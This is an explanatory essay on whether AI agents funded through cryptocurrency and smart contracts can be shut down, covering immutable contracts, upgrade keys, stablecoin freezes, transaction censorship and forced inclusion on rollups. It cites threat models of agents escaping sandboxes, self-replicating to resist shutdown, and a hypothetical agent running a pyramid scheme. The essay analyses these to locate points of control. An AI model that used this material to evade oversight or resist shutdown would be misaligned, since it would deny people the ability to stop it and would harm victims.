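# Immutable contracts, freezable funds and the claim that an AI agent is unstoppable

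## What does it mean to call an AI agent unstoppable?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. Some developers now give their agents cryptocurrency to spend, and a few put that money in a smart contract. A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain, can hold money and runs when a transaction calls it. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and keep in agreement, so no bank can close an account on it. Both people who build such agents and people who worry about them have called these agents unstoppable.

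The developer of one such agent, Costanza, announced it on the forum Hacker News in May 2026. "He has no operator; not even I can turn him off," wrote aruss in *Show HN*. In the same post, aruss asked readers to donate ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain, "to keep him going", and explained that in each round somebody has to run Costanza's model on a suitable machine in return for a bounty. Costanza would therefore stop if the donations ran out or nobody took the bounty, even though its builder cannot turn it off.

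### One payment, from decision to settlement

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one small purchase. Suppose an agent buys a one-cent weather forecast from a website that takes payment through x402, an open standard for charging programs per web request. The steps below follow the documentation for Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, and its blockchain, Base.

1. The agent asks for the forecast. The site answers that it wants payment and lists the price, the recipient, and the tokens and chains it accepts. The model decides to pay. The model, its inputs and the machine that runs it are together the decision-maker, and the money the agent can spend is the treasury.
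2. The agent's software signs the payment with a private key, the secret number whose holder can sign transactions from a blockchain address. Strictly, nobody holds cryptocurrency. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, people hold keys, and the funds stay on the ledger. Self-custody means holding the key oneself, with no bank or exchange in between.
3. The agent sends the signed payment to the site, which passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the chain. Coinbase's facilitator also screens payments for sanctioned parties and suspicious transactions. If the payment passes, the site prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle.
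4. The facilitator submits the payment to Base. Base is a rollup, a faster chain that posts its results to a base chain, in this case Ethereum. A single operator, the sequencer, puts Base's transactions in order, and after about 200 milliseconds the payment is in a block. This acceptance of a transaction into a block is called inclusion.
5. The transaction calls a smart contract. A dollar price on Base means USDC, which is a stablecoin: a token that aims to keep the value of a currency, usually with a company behind it that issues it and can freeze it. For USDC that company is Circle. The USDC contract checks the agent's signature, lowers the agent's balance by one cent and raises the site's.
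6. About two minutes later Base has posted a batch with the payment in it to Ethereum. There the validators, the computer operators who propose and vote on blocks, build further blocks on top of it. After about 20 minutes the payment is, in Base's estimate, practically impossible to reverse.

If the agent had paid in ether, Circle would have had no part in the payment. Ether has no issuer because it is a native coin, which the chain itself creates. An ether balance depends on the chain's consensus rules, which its nodes (the computers that keep and check the ledger) use to decide which blocks and balances are valid. A change to those rules that old software rejects is called a hard fork, and everyone must then choose which version to run.

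Rollups usually add another party, the holder of an upgrade key, which is a key or group of keys that can replace a contract's code or a chain's core contracts. L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, reports in its profile *Base Chain* that two committees jointly held this power over Base as of October 2026. One of them belongs to Coinbase, and a change takes effect as soon as both have signed. Base describes the same arrangement as approval by 9 of 12 entities, including Coinbase. An immutable contract is a smart contract whose code no key holder can replace.

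A private key controls the treasury in this example. A treasury can also sit in a contract that has no private key, as Costanza's does, and the contract's code then determines when money leaves. But a contract acts only when somebody sends it a transaction. It is also an impractical place to run a large language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that every validator has to repeat every computation on the chain, which makes heavy computation expensive. The model therefore runs on a computer elsewhere, and the contract needs some evidence that the answer it receives is genuine. Costanza relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor. A TEE hides a program from the machine's owner and can prove which program ran, but it doesn't prevent the owner from unplugging the machine.

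### What the definitions require

The August 2026 version of the survey by Allen and colleagues, from the academic blockchain group IC3, also defines "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". They may also have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but the only requirement is that they cannot be shut down. An agent that copied itself from machine to machine faster than anyone could delete the copies would meet the definition without owning any cryptocurrency. If one company could switch off the only server an agent ran on, that agent would not meet the definition, even if nobody could touch its funds.

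According to Allen and colleagues, such agents could arise in two ways. Someone may deploy an agent so that it persists, possibly with malicious intent, or an agent built for ordinary service may escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and replicate.

The word "cannot" in the definition is probably too strong. Allen and colleagues go on to ask which technical and institutional mechanisms could reliably detect these agents and shut them down on infrastructure where no single party can intervene. That question would have no answer if the agents were impossible to shut down by definition. It makes more sense if "cannot" means that no single party can shut the agent down, though several acting together perhaps could.

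Related terms require less of an agent than "unstoppable" does. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title for autonomous systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources. That definition requires economic independence, but an agent could meet it and still have an owner who can switch it off. "Autonomous" requires even less. Olas, a project that builds agents for blockchains, calls the agents in its *Threat model* autonomous, although each has an owner who sets it up and can shut it down.

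The relevant property is what engineers call liveness, meaning that a system keeps running, as distinct from running correctly when it does. A TEE can prove that the right program produced yesterday's decision, but it can't ensure that anyone runs the program today. An agent also doesn't inherit the liveness of its blockchain. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, as Allen and colleagues note, but keeping savings in bitcoin doesn't make an agent's model any more reliable. The builder of Costanza evidently saw this gap, since the launch post lists a deposit that is forfeited on failure among the mechanisms for keeping the agent live.

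### Four things to stop and five ways to intervene

In the claim "it cannot be stopped", "it" could mean more than one thing. A hypothetical case in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) helps to tell these meanings apart. A person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

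Somebody might want to stop the contract's code, which sets the scheme's rules. They might also want to stop the money, both what the victims have paid in and what the agent has withdrawn, or the decision-maker, which launched this scheme and may launch others. They might even want to stop the effects already caused: the victims' losses and whatever the agent has bought with the proceeds.

An agent, its contract and its money can each be stopped without stopping the others. Marino and Juels observe that the contract may go on attracting victims after the agent has become inactive. Somebody could also freeze every coin in the scheme while the agent writes a new contract. Every Ethereum account records code and money separately. Its four fields hold a counter, a balance, a fingerprint of its stored data and a fingerprint of its code. *Ethereum accounts* describes only a contract's code as unchangeable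 after deployment, while the balance changes with every payment in or out.

"Stopped" is as loose a word as "it". At least five different acts go under that name:

- Editing changes the rules, either a contract's code or the chain's own. It takes an upgrade key or, for consensus rules, enough people willing to run new software.
- Blocking keeps a transaction from going through and leaves the balance as it was. A facilitator can decline to submit a payment, and a sequencer can leave it out of its blocks. Sometimes blocking amounts to delay: on Base, L2BEAT reports, users can go around a failed sequencer by sending the transaction through Ethereum, at the cost of a wait of up to 12 hours.
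- Freezing makes money immovable at an address. Circle can bar an address from sending or receiving its stablecoins on every chain where it issues them. The bar covers everything of Circle's at that address, since the company cannot pick out individual tokens. Circle can also pause the whole USDC contract, which halts transfers for every user at once.
- Seizing goes further than freezing and moves the money elsewhere. A court officer with the private key could do this, and so could a thief.
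- Switching off ends the operation of the decision-maker. It need not touch the money, which stays where it was.

No act on this list directly reverses the effects of what the agent has done. Someone who seizes the proceeds of a fraud may be able to repay the victims, but if the agent has already spent the money on a cyberattack, recovering it won't undo the attack.

### The faulty inference

With these distinctions in hand, the usual route to the word "unstoppable" is easier to examine. It has three steps:

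1. Nobody can change the contract's code.
2. So nobody can control the money in the contract.
3. So nobody can stop the agent.

The opening claim holds only if there is no upgrade key. Even then, drawing a conclusion about the money from the code requires a further premise, that control of the money depends only on whether anyone can edit the code. This is true only if the code gives nobody the right to withdraw or pause, the token has no issuer able to freeze it, validators and sequencers keep including the contract's transactions, and the consensus rules stay the same. An immutable contract full of USDC doesn't meet these conditions, because its balance is an entry in another contract, which Circle controls.

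Marino and Juels come close to making this move when they write that accounts "generally" cannot be frozen because blockchains are decentralised and immutable. But they list exceptions: controls in stablecoins, exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, "escape hatches" in some contracts, and a rollback of the chain, which they say has happened at least once on Ethereum. They also argue that an agent could learn to avoid some of these controls, such as by using exchanges with lax identity checks. The exceptions therefore show that control is possible, but not that it would work against an agent that tried to avoid it.

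Concluding that an agent can't be stopped because its money can't be requires assuming that money is all the agent needs, or that money will always buy the rest. The agent's model has to run on hardware that somebody owns and powers, and somebody has to be willing to take payment for running it. If every host refused, the agent would make no decisions, even with a full treasury. The Costanza post contains a compressed version of this mistake, since the builder's lack of an off switch does not mean that nobody else has one.

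The fact that somebody could stop an agent is an equally poor reason to conclude that it is safe. That person may not act, or may act after the harm is done.

Each missing premise corresponds to a layer, a level at which some party can block, freeze, move or change something an agent depends on. The table lists the main layers.

| Layer | What somebody controls there | Who | What the control can do |
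|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | The right to sign for an address | The agent's software, its developer or a custodian | Spend or seize the money; refuse to sign |
| Contract code | The rules for money in the contract | Holders of an upgrade key, if one exists | Edit the rules, including who may withdraw |
| Inclusion | Which transactions enter blocks | Validators; on a rollup, the sequencer | Block or delay payments |
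| Consensus rules | Which blocks and balances count as valid | Those who run the chain's software; on a rollup, often the upgrade-key holders | Edit the rules, and through them freeze or seize |
| Token | Balances of one stablecoin | The issuer, such as Circle | Freeze an address; pause all transfers |
| Payment services | Access to sellers and to ordinary money | Facilitators, exchanges, merchants | Refuse a payment; identify the payer |
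| Decision-maker | The model, its inputs and its machine | Hosts, hardware owners, model suppliers, people paid to run it | Switch the agent off or decline to run it |

One company can appear in several rows. Circle issues USDC and runs a facilitator that submits x402 payments. Coinbase runs a facilitator and an exchange, and holds one of the two votes on changes to Base's core contracts. An agent that pays for its computing in USDC on Base therefore depends on fewer independent parties than the number of layers suggests.

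Those who hold one of these powers may not use it. The enforcement threshold is the level of harm, certainty or political support at which they intervene, and it varies widely between layers. A facilitator can refuse a payment on its own authority in seconds, but a hard fork of Ethereum needs operators in many countries to agree that the case justifies changing the rules, and then to install the new software.

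## What is fixed when a contract's code cannot be changed?

On Ethereum, a contract's code can almost never be edited, even if its operators have changed the contract's behaviour dozens of times. How much this implies about the money in the contract depends on where the rules are stored, who can change the settings, and which other contracts the code relies on.

### Code at an address

A developer deploys a contract by sending a transaction that contains compiled code and has no recipient. Ethereum stores the code at a new address, which it derives from the creator's address and either a running counter or a number the creator chooses. Anyone who sends a transaction to that address runs that code. Ethereum has no operation for overwriting the code, and the developer has no special access. Marino and Juels write that a contract's code cannot be altered, "even by its creator", although elsewhere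 they say this holds only "in most cases".

A contract's code used to be easier to replace. A contract may contain a self-destruct instruction, which originally deleted the contract's code and data and sent its remaining ether to another address. A developer who had planned for this could then deploy different code at the same address. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) calls such contracts metamorphic and describes them as uncommon. A hard fork of Ethereum in 2024 largely prevented this. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025) explains that the instruction now deletes a contract only in the same transaction that created it, and otherwise just sends the ether away. Whoever may trigger the instruction can therefore still empty the contract of ether, even though its code remains.

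### How a fixed address gets new rules

Nobody can change the code at an address, but a developer can arrange for different code to run when somebody uses it. The Ethereum documentation page *Upgrading smart contracts* describes several ways to do this. The most common is a proxy, a small contract that keeps the money and the records and forwards calls to a separate logic contract that contains the rules.

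Suppose a user asks a proxy for a withdrawal. The proxy has no withdrawal function, so a catch-all function runs instead. It looks up the logic contract's address in the proxy's storage, which is the data the contract keeps on the chain, and calls that address with an instruction named delegatecall. Delegatecall runs the logic contract's code on the proxy's data and balance, as if the proxy contained the code, whereas an ordinary call would run it on the logic contract's own data. The user therefore receives money from the proxy under rules stored in the logic contract.

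To upgrade, the holder of the upgrade key deploys a new logic contract and has the proxy store its address in place of the old one. Neither the proxy's code nor the old logic contract's code changes, but the next call runs the new rules on the same money, and those rules could send all of it to the keyholder. Jin and colleagues report that an attacker who had compromised an administrator's wallet at the crypto project Zoth pointed the project's proxies to malicious code, and the project lost $8.4 million. Upgrades are also routine. The USDC contract on Ethereum had been upgraded three times by the end of 2024.

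A proxy isn't always upgradeable. Developers who need thousands of identical contracts often deploy cheap clones, each forwarding its calls to one address written into its own code. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi and Adams, 2025) found that 14.2% of the 50 million contracts deployed by September 2022 were proxies, and that 29.4% of these were clones of this kind. Nobody can redirect such a clone, although the contract at that address may be an upgradeable proxy.

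Upgrade keys also differ in how many people have to agree to a change. According to OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, the documentation of a code library for building proxies, the power to upgrade can belong to a single address, a multi-signature wallet that needs signatures from several keyholders, or an organisation whose members vote. Some projects add a timelock, which delays an approved change for a fixed period. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money during that period, but the timelock also delays urgent repairs.

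Smart contracts on Solana, another large blockchain, can be changed by default, whereas a contract on Ethereum is immutable unless its developer built a way around that. A Solana program, as smart contracts are known there, normally has an upgrade authority, an address whose holder can replace the program's code directly, with no proxy. The holder can make the program immutable by setting the authority to none, after which nobody can restore the authority. Anyone can check on the chain whether this has been done. Making a program immutable does not by itself free an agent from its operator. For *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent whose every step is checked by a program on Solana's test network, but the operator of the agent's machine can still halt or seize the agent.

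### An immutable contract with an owner

Upgrades are only one way to change what a contract does. The contract below, in simplified pseudocode, has no proxy, no upgrade key and no self-destruct instruction, so its code is fully immutable.

```
contract Vault
  owner = the deployer;  paused = false;  balance = {}
  deposit():
    balance[caller] += ether received
  withdraw(amount):
    require not paused and balance[caller] >= amount
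    balance[caller] -= amount;  send amount to caller
  setPaused(value):
    require caller == owner;  paused = value
  setOwner(new):  require caller == owner;  owner = new
```

Suppose an agent deposits 5 ether, and the owner then sets `paused` to true. Every withdrawal the agent attempts fails at the `require` line for as long as the owner leaves `paused` set to true. The agent's recorded balance is still 5 ether, and the code has not changed. Deposits still work, because `deposit` doesn't check `paused`.

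The owner of this contract can freeze the 5 ether but can't take it, because no function lets the owner send other people's ether anywhere. A contract deployed with one additional function that allowed this would be just as immutable. The owner can also give up the role by calling `setOwner` with an address for which nobody has the private key. The pause switch then stays in its current position forever, so withdrawals are either permanently blocked or can never be paused again.

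Here the owner changes the contract's state, the stored data that transactions can update. State includes balances, fees, spending limits, the owner's identity and allowlists, which are lists of addresses permitted to do something. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a token whose owner can adjust the transfer fee. By setting the fee to 100%, the owner can seize the full amount of every payment between users.

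The title of a 2023 paper on centralisation risk, *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners*, is a fair description of contracts like these. A function that only one privileged user can call makes the whole contract dependent on that user. Immutability does not weaken this dependence and arguably strengthens it, because users of Vault cannot remove the owner's role without changing the code, which is fixed.

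### Code that somebody else can change

A contract with no owner may still rely on other people's contracts. Jin and colleagues found that the median Ethereum transaction involving a contract in 2024 ran code from four contracts. Even if the contract the user called has no owner and cannot be upgraded, any of the others may have an owner or be upgradeable.

Tokens are the simplest case. If Vault held USDC instead of ether, its `withdraw` function would have to call the USDC contract, whose code Circle can replace.

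Another common dependency is a price feed. Suppose an agent's treasury may sell ether only while the price is above $3,000. A contract can't look up a market price on the internet, so it relies on an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto the chain. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee where the data came from, but not that the data is correct. Whoever controls the feed, or the market behind it, can therefore cause or prevent a sale. Lin and colleagues found that about 1% of the contracts they examined took a key value from one external contract, with no second source to check it against.

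Some contracts pay out only when they receive a valid proof, such as one from a TEE showing that a certain program made the decision. A separate verifier contract often checks the proof. Anyone who could replace that verifier with one that accepts everything could approve their own withdrawals without changing the main contract's code. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a paper about bridges, which move assets between chains, therefore scores control of the verifier separately from control of upgrades. It also distinguishes applications that chose their verifier from those that inherited the choice from a provider, who may be able to change it.

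Each of these cases requires checking who can change the address that the contract calls and who can change what the code at that address does. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes a design in which the main contract is immutable but stores the addresses of "satellite" contracts, which can be replaced by changing those addresses. A hard-coded address cannot be changed, but if there is a proxy at that address, the holder of the proxy's upgrade key can still change the result.

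### How many contracts have an owner or an upgrade key?

Lin and colleagues made the most direct count of privileged roles. They analyzed 244,424 contracts whose developers had published the source code on Etherscan, a website for inspecting Ethereum, as of November 2023, excluding duplicates and contracts with fewer than two transactions. Their software traced which functions only a privileged caller can run, what those functions change, and whether the code also requires several signatures or a delay. It flagged 82,446 contracts (33.7%) for at least one of six defects. In 30.3% of all contracts, a single address could change critical variables. Only 1.4% were proxies that a single address could upgrade, so a single address could change a contract's settings far more often than it could replace the code.

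In samples checked by hand, 93.7% of the software's findings were correct, but 14 of 96 contracts it had passed also had a defect. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the overall share from 34% to roughly 41%, though 96 contracts is a small sample. No such correction can show who controls an owner's address, because the source code shows only that a contract has an owner. The address may belong to a multi-signature wallet. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence of how many contracts have a powerful owner than of how many depend on one person's key.

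Wang and colleagues looked for upgrades that had taken place. They searched the first 18 million blocks of Ethereum and the first 32 million of BSC, a similar chain that grew out of the exchange Binance, for contracts that had used delegatecall on more than one target. In 830,387 of these, the target's address came from storage and could therefore change. It had changed in 83,085, about 10%. The search missed ordinary proxies that have only ever had one logic contract, so the number of upgradeable contracts must be higher than 830,387. Etherscan and its BSC counterpart failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts, or 77%, so the absence of an upgrade on these sites is weak evidence that a contract has not been upgraded.

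Counts of contracts also give a lot of weight to mass-produced copies. According to Jin and colleagues, 11 deployers had created half of the 41 million contracts alive on Ethereum at the end of 2024. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead looks at how much money contracts hold, because it examines what an attacker with a quantum computer could gain by working out administrators' keys. Of the 500 contracts that held the most ether, at least 70 had an administrator, and those 70 held about 2.5 million ether. The researchers identified them from standard log entries that contracts emit when an administrator or a logic contract changes. The count is a minimum because this method misses contracts whose developers gave those log entries other names. The researchers also count about $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokenised assets under administrators'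 keys. That is many times the value of the 2.5 million ether, so most of the money that a keyholder could reach is in tokens.

These studies measure different things, and none covers contracts that hold money for AI agents. Still, they show that owners and upgrade keys are common, so knowing only that a treasury is in a smart contract gives almost no reason to think that nobody controls it.

### Without an owner, nobody can make repairs

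A developer who gives up every key can no longer interfere with a contract, even to help. The theft from Balancer, a decentralised exchange, on 3 November 2025 is an unusually clear example of this drawback, because some of the affected contracts could still be paused and others could not.

Balancer keeps its traders' funds in contracts called pools. In certain pools, the code rounded some amounts in the wrong direction, and attackers exploited this years-old error to take more than $100 million on nine blockchains. The security firm Trail of Bits had reported the same flaw in an earlier type of pool in October 2021 but could not determine whether it was exploitable, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The library containing the flaw was outside the scope of the firm's 2022 review of the newer pools.

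Balancer had designed these pools to become immutable in stages. They could be paused for a fixed period after deployment, and then the power to pause them expired. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that this period had ended for the version 5 pools, and the theft succeeded there. The version 6 pools could still be paused. A monitoring system detected the attack and triggered a pause, and those pools avoided heavy losses, according to ForkLog. Nobody had edited the code of the version 5 pools. It compared the date with a deadline and stopped allowing pauses once the deadline had passed.

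A pause switch often fails to save the money. Elem and Talmon examined 52 well-documented interventions in crypto emergencies. Where a fixed group of keyholders could act alone, they took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the incident and succeeded in only 38% of cases. Some attacks finish within a single transaction, before anyone can react. The 52 cases are not a random sample, so the percentage is rough, but it suggests that giving up a pause switch means losing less protection than the Balancer case alone would imply.

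Keeping the upgrade keys has its own risks. Wang and colleagues collected 37 security incidents that involved upgrades, with more than $400 million at stake. In 14 of them, someone used the upgrade mechanism to insert malicious code, causing $115 million in losses. These figures don't show whether keeping or giving up the keys is safer overall, because nobody has counted the thefts that a missing upgrade key prevented or the bugs that an upgrade quietly fixed.

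*Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (2025) cites the 2016 theft from The DAO and the 2017 Parity wallet bug as early examples of the problems that arise when a contract's code cannot be repaired. Quantum computers could cause more. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* warns that if they break the mathematics behind certain proofs, upgrading Ethereum will not repair verifiers in existing contracts. An attacker could then withdraw more than they had deposited from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and the theft might go unnoticed until a pool was empty. Tornado Cash's main contracts have no owner who could step in, which also mattered when a US appeals court ruled on sanctions against them in 2024.

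Depositors can sometimes get around a flaw themselves by moving their money to a corrected contract, but only if the old code still lets them withdraw. If an agent keeps its treasury in a contract with no owner, no court officer or developer can touch the money, but a thief can still take it if the code has a bug like Balancer's.

### What immutability proves about the money

Anyone who reads Vault's ten lines of code can see that ether can leave only through `withdraw`, that each withdrawal lowers the caller's recorded balance by the same amount, and that no caller can withdraw more than that balance. Because the code is immutable, this will remain true as long as Ethereum's consensus rules stay the same. The owner can't later add another way to take ether out, and a bank's customers have no equivalent protection.

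But this guarantee covers only the conditions under which money may leave, so the agent may still be unable to withdraw, for example because the owner has paused withdrawals. It also doesn't ensure that whoever withdraws the money is entitled to it, because the contract checks only the address, and a thief who has copied the agent's private key can use the same address. The code may also differ from what its developer meant, and immutability then preserves the mistake, as it did with the rounding error in Balancer's pool.

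A developer could remove the owner from Vault by deleting the last three lines and every mention of `owner` and `paused`. Nobody could then use the contract to stop a withdrawal, but the agent would still have to get its transaction into a block.

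## Who can keep an agent's transactions off the chain?

An agent withdrawing its ether from the ownerless version of Vault can't put the transaction into a block itself. Several companies and validators handle the transaction first, and any of them can leave it out. On Ethereum this usually only delays the transaction, because a different validator gets a turn 12 seconds later. Most rollups don't rotate block production this way.

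### From wallet to block

An agent's software often sends its signed transactions to a node service, a company that runs Ethereum nodes for others. The service normally passes them on to the network, but it can refuse. Infura, one such service, refused sanctioned users in March 2022, according to *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023). The agent can get around this by switching to another service or running its own node.

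The transaction then waits in the mempool, a public pool of pending transactions. In every 12-second slot, Ethereum picks one validator at random to propose a block. Validators can fill the block themselves, but over 90% have adopted MEV-Boost, software that lets them hand this work to specialists called builders, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026). Builders take transactions from the mempool, add others they received privately, and bid for the slot. They send their blocks to relays, intermediaries that check the blocks and offer the best bid to the validator. The validator signs the most profitable offer without seeing the transactions in it, and other validators then vote on the block.

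A builder can omit a transaction, and a relay can reject any block that contains it. The proposing validator can't exclude individual transactions from a block it hasn't seen, but it can choose which relays to use or build its own block. *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) rates the influence of builders and relays as high and that of the voting validators as low, because a validator that withholds its vote risks a penalty.

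### How long does partial exclusion delay a transaction?

Let c be the share of slots filled by block producers that exclude the transaction. If each slot is an independent draw, the transaction has a 1 − c chance of getting in at each one. The chance that it first gets in at slot n is cⁿ⁻¹(1 − c), so it takes 1/(1 − c) slots on average. The last column gives the time by which 99% of such transactions would be in a block.

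| Share excluding (c) | Average wait | 99% are in within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 slots, or 24 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 0.9 | 10 slots, or 2 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| 0.99 | 100 slots, or 20 minutes | about 92 minutes |

So a filter that nearly every block producer applies still delays the agent's transaction by less than two hours in almost every case. The formula treats slots as independent, which is only approximately true. Ethereum draws validators at random, but builders win slots at auction, and one builder may win several in a row. The formula also assumes that the transaction offers a high enough fee and reaches the producers who would accept it.

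The wait can become permanent if validators also refuse to build on blocks that contain the transaction. Suppose 60% of validators do this. When one of the other 40% includes the transaction, the majority withholds its votes and builds on the previous block instead, so the block with the transaction drops off the chain. The same thing happens at every later attempt, so the transaction never gets in, even though the formula would give an average wait of 30 seconds. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no chain run by validators can guarantee inclusion once more than half of them behave this way, and that the same limit applies to chains run by miners, such as Bitcoin.

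### The Tornado Cash filter

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash. It was unclear whether the law required block producers to exclude its transactions, but many did. Ethereum still relied on miners then. Ethermine, a group with 22% of the mining power, went from producing about 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions to about 21. Other miners' numbers fell by 50% to 65%, mostly because fewer people were using the service.

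Ethereum replaced its miners with validators that September, and relays became the main filter. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that 46% of all blocks over the next two months came through the relay of Flashbots, a company that also builds blocks. None of these blocks contained a Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal. In November the average Tornado Cash transaction waited 29.3 seconds, compared with 8.7 seconds for other transactions with similar fees in the same blocks.

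The simple model fits reasonably well. The extra 20.6 seconds are about 1.7 slots, which the formula gives when c is roughly 0.63. That is higher than 46%, but validators were adopting relays quickly during those two months, so the share in November was probably above the average.

The filters also missed some transactions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of Ethereum's block auctions, found that when the Treasury updated its list on 8 November 2022, even Flashbots, which had filtered consistently until then, let through transactions with the newly listed addresses. Some senders apparently avoided the mempool. In early 2023, 16.8% of Tornado Cash transactions reached a block without Wahrstätter and colleagues seeing them in the mempool, compared with 3.5% of all transactions.

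Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals fell from 16,347 in July 2022 to 1,630 in October, far more than a 20-second delay could explain. Its website had gone offline, and most people probably couldn't use the contracts without it. An agent that calls contracts directly would not need the website.

The share of blocks from filtering relays fell from 80% in November 2022 to 27% in May 2023, after many validators switched to relays that don't filter (The Block, *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*, 2023). A US court has since ruled against the Tornado Cash sanctions, but some relays still filter by the sanctions list. In the latest daily snapshot from MEV Watch, a site that tracks them, three such relays made about 39% of deliveries to validators.

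The 39% reflects relays' stated policies, and MEV Watch doesn't inspect blocks to see whether they excluded a transaction. It also counts a block once for every relay that delivers it, so the snapshot has 15,287 deliveries for a day with 7,200 slots. It omits blocks that validators build themselves. Taken at face value, a c of 0.39 means an average wait of about 20 seconds.

Builders are more concentrated than relays. The three largest in the snapshot, Titan, Quasar and BuilderNet, produced 86% of the blocks that came through relays, or about 78% of the day's slots. If all three excluded an agent's transactions and everyone else accepted them, the average wait would still be under a minute.

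### Rollups with a single sequencer

On most large rollups, one operator decides whether to include each ordinary transaction, so c is effectively 0 or 1. Base's *Overview* states that the chain runs with a single active sequencer. Its operator keeps four more on standby, but L2BEAT's *Sequencing* notes that these protect only against outages, since the same operator controls them all. A user whom the sequencer ignores can still use forced inclusion, which means sending the transaction to a contract on Ethereum that the rollup's nodes must read. How long this takes depends on the rollup.

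On Base, the user sends the transaction to a contract on Ethereum named OptimismPortal. Base calls this a deposit, even if it contains no money. Every Base block refers to an Ethereum block, and under the rules the sequencer can't move on to a newer Ethereum block without including the deposits made in it. The sequencer can delay this by continuing to refer to an older block, but once its blocks are more than 1,800 seconds ahead of the Ethereum block they refer to, Base's nodes reject any that contain ordinary transactions. The sequencer would therefore have to exclude every user's ordinary transactions to keep one agent's deposit out for much longer than half an hour.

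It could do that for up to 12 hours (3,600 Ethereum blocks, according to Base's *Glossary*). After that, the nodes produce deposit-only blocks without the sequencer. Optimism's *Forced Transaction*, which describes the same mechanism on a related rollup, also gives 30 minutes in normal operation and 12 hours at worst.

Arbitrum One gives its sequencer more time. The user sends the transaction to the Delayed Inbox, a contract on Ethereum, and if the sequencer hasn't picked it up after 7,200 Ethereum blocks, or 24 hours, anyone can force it onto the chain with a second transaction. The sequencer can keep serving other users in the meantime, but it must take messages from the Delayed Inbox in order, so ignoring one agent's message delays every later message there. Repeated long delays shorten this waiting period to as little as 30 minutes, as Arbitrum's *Forced transactions* explains.

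The Arbitrum chain's owner, whose powers the next section covers, can pause the Delayed Inbox or restrict it to approved senders. This matters more than the delay because a blocked agent can't submit new transactions, although any already waiting can still be forced onto the chain.

Forced inclusion also doesn't guarantee that the transaction works. Arbitrum's nodes drop it if fees on the rollup have risen above the maximum the agent set when signing, or if the agent has used the same sequence number for another transaction in the meantime. The agent also needs ether on Ethereum to pay for forced inclusion. The agent that bought a weather forecast with USDC on Base might have none, in which case somebody else would have to submit the payment on its behalf.

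Even so, the route has worked in practice. EtherWorld's *Not Just Servers* cites Soneium, a rollup whose own operator tried and failed to block transactions.

To move ether from a rollup back to Ethereum, an agent must get its withdrawal included in the rollup and then wait for Ethereum to accept a summary of the rollup's balances that reflects the withdrawal. The wait is normally 6.4 days on Arbitrum One. If the parties who usually submit these summaries stopped, the agent could submit one itself, but L2BEAT reports that it would have to put up a bond of 3,600 ether, more than most agents could put up. On Base the bond is only 0.05 ether, but the agent would also have to produce a cryptographic proof that the summary is correct.

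Starknet, another rollup, gives users no way to trigger forced inclusion themselves. One company, StarkWare, controls all five of Starknet's block proposers. A user StarkWare shuts out can record a request on Ethereum and ask a minority of the rollup's security council to act on it. The council has no deadline and may decline, so the exclusion can be permanent.

### Inclusion lists

Ethereum itself has no forced inclusion. A validator can bypass the builders and relays and include an excluded transaction in a block it builds itself, but no user can force it to. Ethereum's developers plan to change this with fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL, or EIP-7805).

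In each slot, a committee of 16 validators would watch the mempool, and each member would publish a list of transactions that belong in the block. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) gives the maximum list size as 8 kilobytes. The other validators would vote only for a block that included the listed transactions, unless these were invalid or the block was full. A single willing committee member could then get a transaction included.

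If 90% of validators left a transaction off their lists, the probability that all 16 committee members would do so is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, and the average wait would fall from 2 minutes to about 15 seconds. At 99%, it would fall from 20 minutes to under a minute and a half. These figures assume independent draws, as before, and room in the block. They also assume that most validators enforce the lists, so FOCIL would not help against a majority that refuses to vote for blocks containing certain transactions.

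FOCIL was not live as of late 2026. In April, the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 9* (2026) confirmed it as a main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam. The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec* lists a target date of 31 August for the first test network. Developers once expected Hegotá in the second half of 2026, but by August Unlock Blockchain was reporting a target of 2027. The Ethereum project's page on the upgrade, *Hegotá*, gives no date.

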